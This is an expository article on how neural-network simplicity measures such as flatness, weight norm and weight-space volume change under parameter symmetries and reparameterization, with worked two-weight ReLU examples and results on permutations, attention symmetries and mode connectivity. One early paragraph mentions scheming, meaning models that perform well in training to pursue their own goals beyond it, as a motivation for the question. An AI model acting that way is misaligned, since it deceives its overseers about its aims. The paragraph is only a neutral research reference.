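# How flatness, norm and volume measures of neural networks depend on parameterization and symmetry

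## Weights, functions and what makes a simplicity measure well defined

Researchers compute flatness, weight norm and weight-space volume from a trained neural network's weights (its adjustable numbers), often to judge how simple the network is. Each measure may change even when the network's behavior does not, because different weights can produce exactly the same behavior and researchers can write the same weights in different coordinates.

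### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a function from inputs to outputs whose formula contains adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. One full setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one by zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A very small network has one such unit and two weights:

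f(x) = b·ReLU(a·x)

The incoming weight a multiplies the input, the ReLU acts on the product, and the outgoing weight b multiplies the result. When a is positive, the function is zero for negative inputs and a straight line with slope ab for positive ones.

Training adjusts the weights to fit data, and a loss function measures the misfit. Suppose the data consist of a single example, the input 1 with the correct output 1. For positive a the network outputs ab on that input, and half the squared error is

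L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Here the loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the perfect fits form a curve.

The standard training method is gradient descent. It computes the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and takes a small step the other way. In the textbook form that Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, start from, the update is

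θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights together, t counts the steps and η sets the step size. In the two-weight network, the setting (a, b) = (2, 1) has loss 0.5 and gradient (1, 2). A step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.9, 0.8), where ab is 1.52 and the loss is about 0.14. Large networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the data.

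A network generalizes if it also does well on data outside its training set. Modern networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, yet they generalize better than classical learning theory predicts. With so many weights, countless settings of them reach zero training loss, but only some of these generalize. SGD routinely finds ones that do, for reasons that Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko call unclear in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026).

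A popular answer is that training favors simple functions among those that fit the data. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that a broadly applicable way to quantify simplicity "remains elusive", and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes several non-equivalent notions of simplicity in current use.

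Three candidates come from the weights themselves:

- A minimum is flat if the loss rises little when the weights move away from it. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, describes as widely held the view that SGD has a bias toward flat minima and that flat minima generalize better.
- The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training toward low-norm solutions, as *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) explains.
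- Volume is the amount of weight space that a function or a type of solution occupies. According to the volume hypothesis, which Pakman and colleagues test, the settings that fit the training data and generalize well fill much more of weight space than those that fit and generalize badly, so SGD is likelier to land among them.

The question also matters for predictions about the goals of advanced AI systems, some of which assume that training favors simple models. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument that simplicity would favor schemers, which are models that perform well in training to advance their own goals beyond it. He finds discussions of the topic "often problematically vague", both about what simplicity is and about how SGD would select for it. Among the meanings he considers are the length of the program that would reproduce the network's algorithm in an ordinary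 programming language and the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm, though he leaves open how to measure the second. Flatness, norm and volume are more concrete, and they are defined on the weights that training adjusts. They can resolve the vagueness only if they measure a property of the model rather than of its parameterization.

### Symmetry and reparameterization

Two different operations leave a network's function alone, and Kristiadi and colleagues keep them apart. A symmetry moves a point within one parameter space. In the strict form that Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define, it is a transformation g of the weights with

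f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every setting θ and every input x

The two-weight network has a symmetry of this kind. Multiply the incoming weight by a positive number c and divide the outgoing weight by c. A positive factor passes straight through a ReLU, so

(b/c)·ReLU(c·a·x) = (b/c)·c·ReLU(a·x) = b·ReLU(a·x)

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use this rescaling to construct what they call observationally equivalent weights, which give the same output on every possible input. For example, with c = 10, the setting (1, 1), which computes max(x, 0), becomes (10, 0.1), which computes 0.1·max(10x, 0) = max(x, 0).

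The two settings give the same output for every input, not only the training example, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. If one scores as simpler on some measure, the difference comes from the weights alone. Every zero-loss setting of this network has the form (c, 1/c) with c positive and computes the same function. The example can therefore show that a measure gives different values to the same function, but not whether it ranks different functions sensibly.

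A reparameterization changes a network's coordinates without changing the network. Kristiadi and colleagues describe it as an invertible, differentiable map φ from one parameter space to another. A network with weights θ has the new coordinates ψ = φ(θ), and the loss formula becomes L̂(ψ) = L(φ⁻¹(ψ)), which gives the same value for the same network. A symmetry, by contrast, involves only one parameter space and one loss formula.

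Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, study almost the same two-weight model, without the ReLU, and use coordinates that suit it well. For positive a and b they are

w = ab and s = ½ ln(a/b)

The coordinate w is the slope of the function, and s measures how unevenly that slope is split between the two weights. The loss becomes ½(w − 1)², which does not depend on s. The weights (1, 1) become (w, s) = (1, 0), and (10, 0.1) becomes roughly (1, 2.30). Rescaling by c keeps w fixed and adds ln c to s, so the curve of perfect fits is now the straight line w = 1.

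The change of coordinates leaves the networks the same but alters the geometry around them. The straight-line distance between the two settings is about 9.04 in (a, b) and about 2.30 in (w, s). Their midpoint in (a, b) is (5.5, 0.55), where the loss is about 2.05. Their midpoint in (w, s) has a ≈ 3.16 and b ≈ 0.32, where the loss is zero. Areas are equal in the two systems, so a change of coordinates can preserve one geometric quantity while distorting another.

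A change of coordinates can distort curvature. Kristiadi and colleagues give an example in which only the units change. The loss θ² has second derivative 2. In the coordinate ψ = 3θ, the same loss is ψ²/9, and its second derivative is 2/9. For a sum of d such terms, the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) falls from 2^d to (2/9)^d.

They trace the discrepancy to the metric, the rule that assigns lengths to small changes of the weights. The usual metric is Euclidean. It appears in the formulas as the identity matrix, so people leave it out of the notation and then fail to convert it when they change coordinates. In the example, a step of 1 in θ is a step of 3 in ψ, so a metric equal to 1 in θ must equal 1/9 in ψ. Curvature divided by the metric is then 2/1 = 2 before the change and (2/9)/(1/9) = 2 after it.

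### Three tests for a measure

A simplicity measure has to withstand both operations and still carry information. That gives three conditions:

1. It gives equal values to all weight settings that compute the same function.
2. It survives a change of coordinates, or its definition names the extra structure, such as a metric, on which its values depend.
3. Its values are finite, and they differ between at least some networks that compute different functions.

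A simplicity measure is meant to describe the function a network computes, so it should give equal values to all weights that compute the same function. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) argue that complexity belongs to classes of weights that compute the same predictor, rather than to individual members. They distinguish false flatness, which comes from directions in weight space that leave the function unchanged, from the intrinsic flatness that remains once those directions are removed.

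Invariance under the known symmetries mostly, but not fully, ensures that a measure gives the same value to all weights that compute the same function. Dong and Cheng point out that the set of weights computing one function can be larger than an orbit, which is the set of weights that symmetries can reach from a given setting. In the two-weight network, any setting with b = 0 computes the zero function, but no positive factor turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0). An invariant measure may therefore meet the requirement for ordinary networks but fail it for those with inactive or duplicate neurons.

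The condition on coordinates requires disclosing the metric as much as it requires invariance. Kristiadi and colleagues show that any metric gives consistent curvature values if it is converted properly when the coordinates change. Consistency therefore cannot determine which metric is right, so anyone who proposes a measure has to name a metric and defend that choice.

A flatness measure still requires a choice of metric after the symmetries are removed. Miyagawa defines flatness on the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point, so its value is the same along each orbit. But the definition starts by fixing a metric on that space, and a different metric would generally give different values. Transforming the metric correctly under reparameterization does not account for symmetries either, a problem that Kristiadi and colleagues leave for future work. Their corrected curvature can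 still differ between the equivalent weight settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

A simplicity measure must also give finite values that distinguish between networks. Invariance does not guarantee this, since a measure that assigns 0 to every network is invariant. Volume can fail in a similar way. Dinh and colleagues consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and measure the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. They prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so it cannot rank those minima. The volume can be infinite only because the weights can grow without limit. In their experiments, Pakman and colleagues restrict each of N weights to +1 or −1, so volume becomes a finite count out of 2^N settings.

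A measure can guarantee equal values for equal functions by ignoring the weights and using only inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues do this by fitting polynomials to a network's outputs along straight paths between data points. They score the network by the degrees of the polynomials, counting terms with larger coefficients more heavily. Changing the weights without changing the function cannot alter this score. The choice of input coordinates still matters, however, since, as Dinh and colleagues note, an invertible preprocessing step can greatly change how steeply a function varies from one input to the next. Zhang and colleagues also want a measure to apply across tasks and architectures, to be computable for large models, and to be something training can optimize. A measure could meet all these practical requirements and still give different values to the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1),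 which produce the same function.

A measure can pass all three tests even if training does nothing to control it. For example, a network's output on one arbitrarily chosen input depends only on the function, needs no metric on the weights, is finite and varies between networks, but there is no reason to expect gradient descent to keep it small. Kristiadi and colleagues offer their geometry as a "guardrail" against inconsistency and do not claim that it predicts generalization better. Training can also control a measure that does not pass the tests. Weight decay acts directly on the norm, even though (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and have different norms.

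Even if a measure is well defined, a claim that training favors low values of it also needs evidence about the training procedure. Portilheiro and colleagues analyze a model in which they add random noise and a penalty on the squared weights to gradient descent, and derive how often each value of the slope w occurs in the long run. The size of the slope, |w|, passes all three tests. If the noise shrinks to zero first and the penalty afterwards, training selects the smallest |w| among the functions that fit equally well. If the noise stays and only the penalty shrinks to zero, the probability of each w depends only on its loss, even though the network, its symmetry and the measure are the same.

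## Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged

Rescaling works in networks of any size, and larger networks have several other symmetries as well. Each comes from a particular component of the architecture. Most of them already appear in a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + u) + v

The matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights of the hidden neurons, one row per neuron, and W₂ holds their outgoing weights, one column per neuron. The vectors u and v are biases, adjustable constants added to the weighted sums. The activation function σ, such as ReLU, acts on each neuron separately. In a deeper network, the same changes apply to any two neighboring layers.

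### The order, scale and sign of neurons

A permutation lists the neurons of a layer in a different order. If P is the matrix that does the reordering, W₁ becomes PW₁, u becomes Pu and W₂ becomes W₂Pᵀ. Since σ treats all neurons alike, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and PᵀP is the identity, so

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pu) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + u) = W₂σ(W₁x + u)

A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and the total for a network is the product of the counts for its layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

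Some architectures restrict the reordering. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, so only whole channels (the outputs of one filter across all positions) can be reordered. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the channels of both must be reordered in the same way. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) wrote a program that derives such constraints from a model's code. ResNet-18 has 20 convolutional layers, but the program finds only 12 sets of channels that can be reordered independently.

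Rescaling uses a diagonal matrix D with one positive entry per neuron. It replaces W₁ with DW₁, u with Du and W₂ with W₂D⁻¹. For ReLU, σ(Dz) = Dσ(z), so D and D⁻¹ cancel, and each neuron has one free continuous scale. The symmetry depends on ReLU having its only kink at zero. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of an activation that cuts off its input at −1 and 1. Multiplying the incoming weights then changes which inputs reach the cutoffs, and no change to the outgoing weights can undo that. Smooth activations such as tanh and GELU also lack the rescaling symmetry, and many transformers use GELU.

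Tanh has a different symmetry, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. A layer of n tanh neurons has 2ⁿ sign patterns and n! orderings, which together give 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings.

### Normalization and attention

Batch normalization subtracts from a neuron's input z its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If the incoming weights grow by a positive factor c, the mean and the standard deviation grow by c as well:

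(cz − c·mean)/(c·sd) = (z − mean)/sd

This symmetry rescales the incoming weights without a compensating change elsewhere, so their overall length has no effect on the function. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the invariance approximate. Layer normalization instead takes the mean and standard deviation over the neurons of a layer, so only a factor common to the whole layer cancels.

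Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have a larger continuous symmetry in their attention heads. A head computes a score for every pair of positions in a text and uses the scores to decide how much information to move between them. If the row vectors x_m and x_n represent positions m and n, the score is

x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

In an attention head of width d, the query weights W_Q and key weights W_K each have d columns and affect the attention scores only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. For any invertible d×d matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q·A and W_K with W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the scores unchanged, because W_Q·A·A⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ. The value weights W_V and output weights W_O, which determine what information the head moves, also enter only as a product, W_V·W_O. Replacing them with W_V·B and B⁻¹·W_O, for any invertible matrix B, therefore leaves the head's output unchanged.

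Each matrix has d² free entries, so a head has d² free dimensions in its query–key pair and another d² in its value–output pair. The language model GPT-2 Small has 144 heads of width d = 64. That gives 8,192 free dimensions per head and about 1.18 million in all, just under 1% of the model's 124.4 million parameters. Reordering the heads within a layer also leaves the function unchanged.

Many newer models have much less of this freedom because they use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation R between the query and key weights that depends on the distance between the two positions. The matrix A then cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the matrices that commute rotate and scale each of d/2 separate pairs of coordinates. That leaves d free dimensions instead of d², or 64 instead of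 4,096 in a head of width 64. Rotary encoding does not affect the value–output symmetry.

The residual stream, the vector that a transformer's layers successively read and add to, has another continuous symmetry. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) considers models with RMSNorm, which divides this vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, so rotating the stream and applying the inverse rotation wherever a layer reads it preserves the function. A model with layer normalization has this symmetry only after it is reparameterized to use RMSNorm.

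### Orbits and the quotient space

In the two-weight network, the orbits of settings with positive a and b are curves, one for each slope w = ab. The quotient space counts each orbit as a single point, so for these settings it is the half-line of positive slopes.

| Symmetry | Free choices | Typical orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of n neurons | n! orderings | separate points |
| Sign flips of n tanh neurons | 2ⁿ patterns | separate points |
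| Rescaling of n ReLU neurons | n positive scales | one connected n-dimensional surface |
| Scaling before batch normalization, n neurons | n positive scales | one connected n-dimensional surface |
| Query–key matrix, head width d | d² dimensions | a surface in two pieces |
| Query–key matrix with rotary encoding | d dimensions | one connected surface |
| Value–output matrix, head width d | d² dimensions | a surface in two pieces |

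Permuting a network's neurons produces finitely many copies of its weights. If the neurons all differ, these copies are isolated, because every reordering moves the weights by at least some fixed distance. A rescaling factor can vary continuously, so the equivalent settings form a curve along which the loss is constant.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) point out in *Flat oceans* that these curves bend, so a straight step along the tangent leaves the orbit. From (1, 1), the tangent leads to (1 + t, 1 − t), where ab = 1 − t² and the loss is ½t⁴, which is tiny for small t but not zero.

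The attention orbits have two disconnected pieces because the determinant of an invertible matrix is either positive or negative, and its sign cannot change along a continuous path of invertible matrices. Swapping two coordinates flips this sign. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this fact to prove that, in linear networks with invertible weight matrices, permutations connect parts of the minimum that continuous symmetry leaves disconnected.

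A path that is not a symmetry can also connect permuted copies. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Şimşek and colleagues that one extra neuron per layer is enough to connect all permuted copies of a minimal tanh network. The extra neuron works like the empty square in a sliding puzzle. While its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the function until they match those of another neuron. The outgoing weights can then shift gradually from that neuron to the extra one, which leaves the first neuron's incoming weights free to change.

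The quotient is well behaved for typical weights. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes it as a smooth space for attention, outside an exceptional set of weights. At exceptional weights, a single sequence of points in the quotient can have two limits. In the two-weight network, for small positive ε, the settings (ε, 1) and (1, ε) lie on the same orbit, so they are the same point in the quotient. As ε shrinks to zero, they approach (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lie on different orbits even though both compute the zero function.

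Deng and colleagues measure how much the symmetries reduce the variety of functions a ReLU network can compute. They bound the weights and count the functions needed to approximate every function the network can compute within a tolerance ε. For S parameters, a count that ignores symmetry grows like ε^(−S). With H rescalable neurons and G orderings of the neurons, they prove an upper bound proportional to ε^(−(S−H))/G and show that the exponent S − H cannot be improved.

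For one layer of 128 neurons, accounting for the orderings of the neurons divides the bound by 128!, about 3.86×10²¹⁵. Accounting for their scales at ε = 0.01 divides it by a further 10²⁵⁶. Rescaling still removes only a small share of the dimensions in wide networks, about 1/(n+1) when every layer of a deep network has n neurons.

### Whether the list is complete

The list could be missing transformations that preserve the function at every weight setting, or changes that preserve it only at particular settings.

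Deng and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks, every quasianalytic map of the entire parameter space that preserves the function combines a fixed permutation with positive rescaling, where the scales may vary with the weights. Quasianalytic maps are very smooth and fully determined by their derivatives at any one point. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks whose hidden layers have at least two channels.

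For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues report theorems from the early 1990s showing that, under stated conditions, the function determines the weights up to permutation and sign flips. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Deng and colleagues prove that the function determines almost all non-degenerate weights up to permutation and rescaling. Which deeper ReLU networks have this property is an open question. Earlier work established it only for particular weights or regions of parameter space.

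Tran and colleagues cite a theorem that the function of a single attention layer determines its weights up to the order of the heads and the invertible matrices A and B. The theorem requires all the weight matrices to have full rank and no two heads to have the same query–key product, which is true of almost all weights. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) also describes this symmetry group as maximal. Tran and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for attention with rotary position embeddings, which has a smaller symmetry group.

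Exceptions arise when a neuron is redundant. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. A dead neuron, which outputs zero on every input, can have any outgoing weights. Zhao and colleagues give the example of ReLU(ax + t), which is dead at both (a, t) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), though no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

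In a deep ReLU network, the weights that produce dead neurons fill a region of positive volume. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron receives only inputs that are zero or positive. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero for every input, and it still does after any sufficiently small change to the weights. If the signs were independent coin flips, a neuron with n inputs would have all negative weights and bias with probability 2^(−(n+1)), so such neurons should be rare in wide layers. This fits with experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, who found, according to Zhao and colleagues, that hidden redundancies became less common with width and more common with depth.

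Some exceptions involve no dead or duplicate neuron. For all x and y,

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x−y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x+y)

since both sides equal ½(|x| + |y| + |x+y|). All three neurons have reversed their incoming weights, which neither permutation nor positive rescaling can do. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue such cases for one hidden layer and give a test for when two ReLU networks are equivalent under the whole catalogue. It groups neurons by the boundary at which they switch on, then compares the total strength of the kink at each boundary and the linear function left over. They also show that the range of internal activity compatible with one function grows as a network gains neurons beyond those it needs.

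Far more weight settings are equivalent if the outputs have to agree only on a particular dataset. Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on images of handwritten digits. They looked for changes to one layer that would leave the outputs on 10,000 training images the same as long as no neuron switched on or off. In the second and third layers, such changes made up 16 to 64% of the layer's dimensions. None of them is a rescaling, which has to alter two layers. Most arise because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for many images, and those images don't constrain its incoming weights. The training loss is equally flat in these directions, but moving along them may change the network's outputs on new images.

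### Whether separately trained networks share a basin

Two training runs from different random starting points end at distant weights. They may have found different solutions, or similar solutions with the neurons in a different order. A common test follows the straight line between the two settings and measures the loss barrier, the largest excess over the losses at the ends:

max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1−λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B)

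If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected, and researchers usually say they lie in the same basin, or low-loss region.

Symmetry alone can create a loss barrier. Swapping the two neurons in the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Halfway between these settings, the weights are (0, 0) and the network computes zero. Rescaling can also create a barrier, as shown by the high loss midway between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

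In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions SGD finds can have their neurons reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with three methods for matching the neurons of two networks. The fastest searches for the ordering that brings one network's weights closest to the other's. Finding the best ordering is intractable in general, so the method improves the ordering one layer at a time, which takes seconds to minutes.

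With matching, Ainsworth and colleagues obtained the first zero-barrier path between independently trained ResNets, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) note in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that reaching a zero barrier required widening ResNet-20 to 32 times its normal width and VGG-16, another image classifier, to 4 times. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, matching lowered the barrier without removing it. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed low-loss solutions, not found by SGD, that no permutation connects. The architecture and its symmetries therefore do not guarantee connectivity, which must come partly from how networks are trained.

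Ito and colleagues cast doubt on the usual explanation for the role of width, that wider networks offer more permutations to choose from. They averaged the weights of very wide networks without any matching and rescaled the outputs before converting them to probabilities. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the loss barrier was 0.087 without matching and 0.173 with it. For VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the barriers were 0.066 and 0.177. In such wide networks, each layer of the averaged network produces roughly a scaled-down sum of the two originals' outputs, so the averaged network predicts like an ensemble of both. A low barrier between wide networks is therefore weak evidence that they are reordered versions of one solution.

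Most of the evidence also concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that a network may need a different permutation for each partner. If all solutions shared one basin, a single permutation of each network should connect it to all the others at once. The paper has only early evidence that this happens. In its experiments, the barrier among three networks falls as the networks get wider.

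Theus and colleagues found that permutations alone did not remove the barrier between small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The average barrier was 1.69 without matching, 0.45 with a learned matching that used only permutations for the residual stream, and 0.00 when the matching could also use rotations. For small GPT-2-style language models, the corresponding barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41. Much of the barrier that remained after permutation thus came from the rotational symmetry of the residual stream.

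Larger tests have been less successful. Tran and colleagues matched attention heads using the query–key and value–output symmetries. They reliably found connections between models when they retrained only the first attention layer from different starting points. With whole models retrained, they found connections only on small datasets and none on ImageNet or three large text datasets, even after extensive searches over head orderings and random seeds.

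If a barrier remains between two models after their weights are matched, the solutions could be truly separate, or the search could have missed the right alignment. Nobody has characterized all the symmetries that act across the layers of a deep transformer, and there is generally no way to certify that a given matching is the best one.

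## Flatness and how rescaling alters it

Rescaling changes how steeply the loss rises around a ReLU network's weights without changing the function the network computes. This is a problem for the flat-minimum hypothesis, the idea that networks at flat minima generalize better than networks at sharp ones.

### Where the hypothesis came from

An early argument for flat minima is based on how precisely the weights must be specified. At a sharp minimum, a small rounding error spoils the fit, so the weights need many digits. Many weights at a flat minimum need only a few, which makes their description shorter. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber combine this with the principle of minimum description length, which favors models with short descriptions, and conclude that flat minima should overfit less.

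They measure the description with a box. Choose a tolerable training error and a weight setting that meets it. Then draw a box around the setting, with edges parallel to the weight axes, inside which the error stays tolerable. If the box extends a distance Δwᵢ to either side of weight i, the number of bits is, up to a constant,

B = −Σᵢ log₂ Δwᵢ

Their algorithm minimizes the training error plus a multiple of B. They tried it on a noisy two-class problem in which the best possible classifier gets 9.27% of cases wrong. Ten networks trained this way had error rates within 0.25 percentage points of that minimum, while ten ordinarily trained networks were 1.10 to 1.37 points above it.

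The formula for B measures the precision of every weight in the same absolute units, so rescaling can change B without changing the function. If a ReLU neuron has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones makes the box twice as wide in 784 directions and half as wide in 10. B therefore falls by 774 bits, although the function is the same. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used sigmoid units, whose smooth S-shaped activation lacks this rescaling symmetry, so their experiments did not have this problem.

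Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, connected flatness to batch size, the number of examples used for each gradient estimate. They trained six classifiers with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data about equally well in most cases, but the large-batch versions did worse on test data and reached much sharper minima, as measured by how far the loss can rise near the solution.

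| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
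| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Small batches give noisier gradients, and Keskar and colleagues suggest that this noise knocks the weights out of narrow basins until they settle in a wide one. In support, they found that large-batch training also reached flat minima with good test accuracy if it started from weights already trained for long enough with small batches.

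It is less clear that sharpness causes the poor test accuracy. Sharpness differs by a factor of about 170 between the two MNIST networks, whose accuracies are 0.2 points apart, but only by a factor of 9 between the shallow CIFAR-100 networks, whose accuracies are 3.1 points apart. When Keskar and colleagues also trained on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The large-batch solution generalized well despite still having a sharpness of 468.

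The accuracy gap turned out to be avoidable. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tried to close it by changing the training procedure. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work that attributes the gap to large-batch training making fewer weight updates, and reports no loss of accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images once the learning rate is adjusted.

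### Two measures of sharpness

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for a small change δ in the weights the Hessian H determines how the loss rises:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Two common summaries are the largest eigenvalue λ_max, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.

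The other kind of measure looks for the worst point within a fixed distance ε. Dinh and colleagues use the form

S_ε(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [L(θ + δ) − L(θ)] / (1 + L(θ))

For small ε this is approximately λ_max·ε²/(2(1 + L(θ))), so it gives much the same information as the largest eigenvalue. The version in the table above searches a box instead of a ball. Each weight w may move by up to ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.001, and the result is multiplied by 100. Keskar and colleagues also computed a version that moves the weights only within a random 100-dimensional subspace, in case the full search had found a high loss in only a few directions. The large-batch solutions were also sharper by this measure.

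The network b·ReLU(a·x) with loss ½(ab − 1)² is small enough to calculate by hand. For positive a, the second derivative of the loss is b² with respect to a, a² with respect to b, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed term. On the curve of perfect fits, where ab = 1, the Hessian is

H = [ b²  1 ; 1  a² ]

with a semicolon separating the rows. Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and its trace is a² + b², so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero belongs to the direction along the curve. The other eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), even though both settings compute max(x, 0).

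The second setting is sharper because a large incoming weight amplifies the effect of any change in the outgoing one. Raising b by 0.01 changes the slope ab by 0.01 at (1, 1) and by 0.1 at (10, 0.1). The loss grows with the square of that change, so it rises to 0.00005 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The second setting is also sharper by the ball measure, since the loss within a distance of 0.1 can reach about 0.011 around (1, 1) and about 0.50 around (10, 0.1).

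### How sharp a copy can be

Dinh and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in ReLU networks of any size. Write θ₁ for the incoming weights of a hidden layer and θ₂ for the outgoing ones. Rescaling by α > 0 gives the setting (αθ₁, θ₂/α), which has the same loss for every θ₁ and θ₂:

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α)

Differentiating both sides twice and solving for the Hessian at the new setting gives

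H(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = D·H(θ₁, θ₂)·D

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for every weight in θ₁ and α for every weight in θ₂. Curvature within the first layer is divided by α², curvature within the second is multiplied by α², and the mixed terms stay as they were. With α = 10, this turns the Hessian [1 1; 1 1] at (1, 1) into [0.01 1; 1 100] at (10, 0.1).

Rescaling can therefore make the largest eigenvalue of a nonzero Hessian at a minimum arbitrarily large. The eigenvalues of such a Hessian are not negative and their sum, the trace, is positive, so at least one diagonal entry γ is positive. If γ belongs to a first-layer weight, rescaling changes it to γ/α². The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it exceeds a chosen bound M when α is smaller than √(γ/M). If γ belongs to a second-layer weight, a large enough α has the same effect. The trace has no upper limit either,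 because it is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue.

*Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) describes a two-layer ReLU network in which rescaling changed the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the predictions.

A measure that tolerates a few steep directions might seem safer than one that depends on the steepest. Some researchers do describe good minima as wide valleys, which may have a handful of large eigenvalues. But in a deep network rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. With K layers of weights, each layer can have its own factor as long as the factors multiply to 1. Take the layer with the fewest weights, n_min of them, and multiply it by β^(K−1) while dividing every other layer by β. Curvature within all the other layers then grows by β². Dinh and colleagues prove that, for large enough β, at least

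r − n_min

eigenvalues exceed any chosen bound, where r is the rank of the Hessian, the number of its eigenvalues that are not zero. They conjecture that in thin, deep networks this could be most of the eigenvalues.

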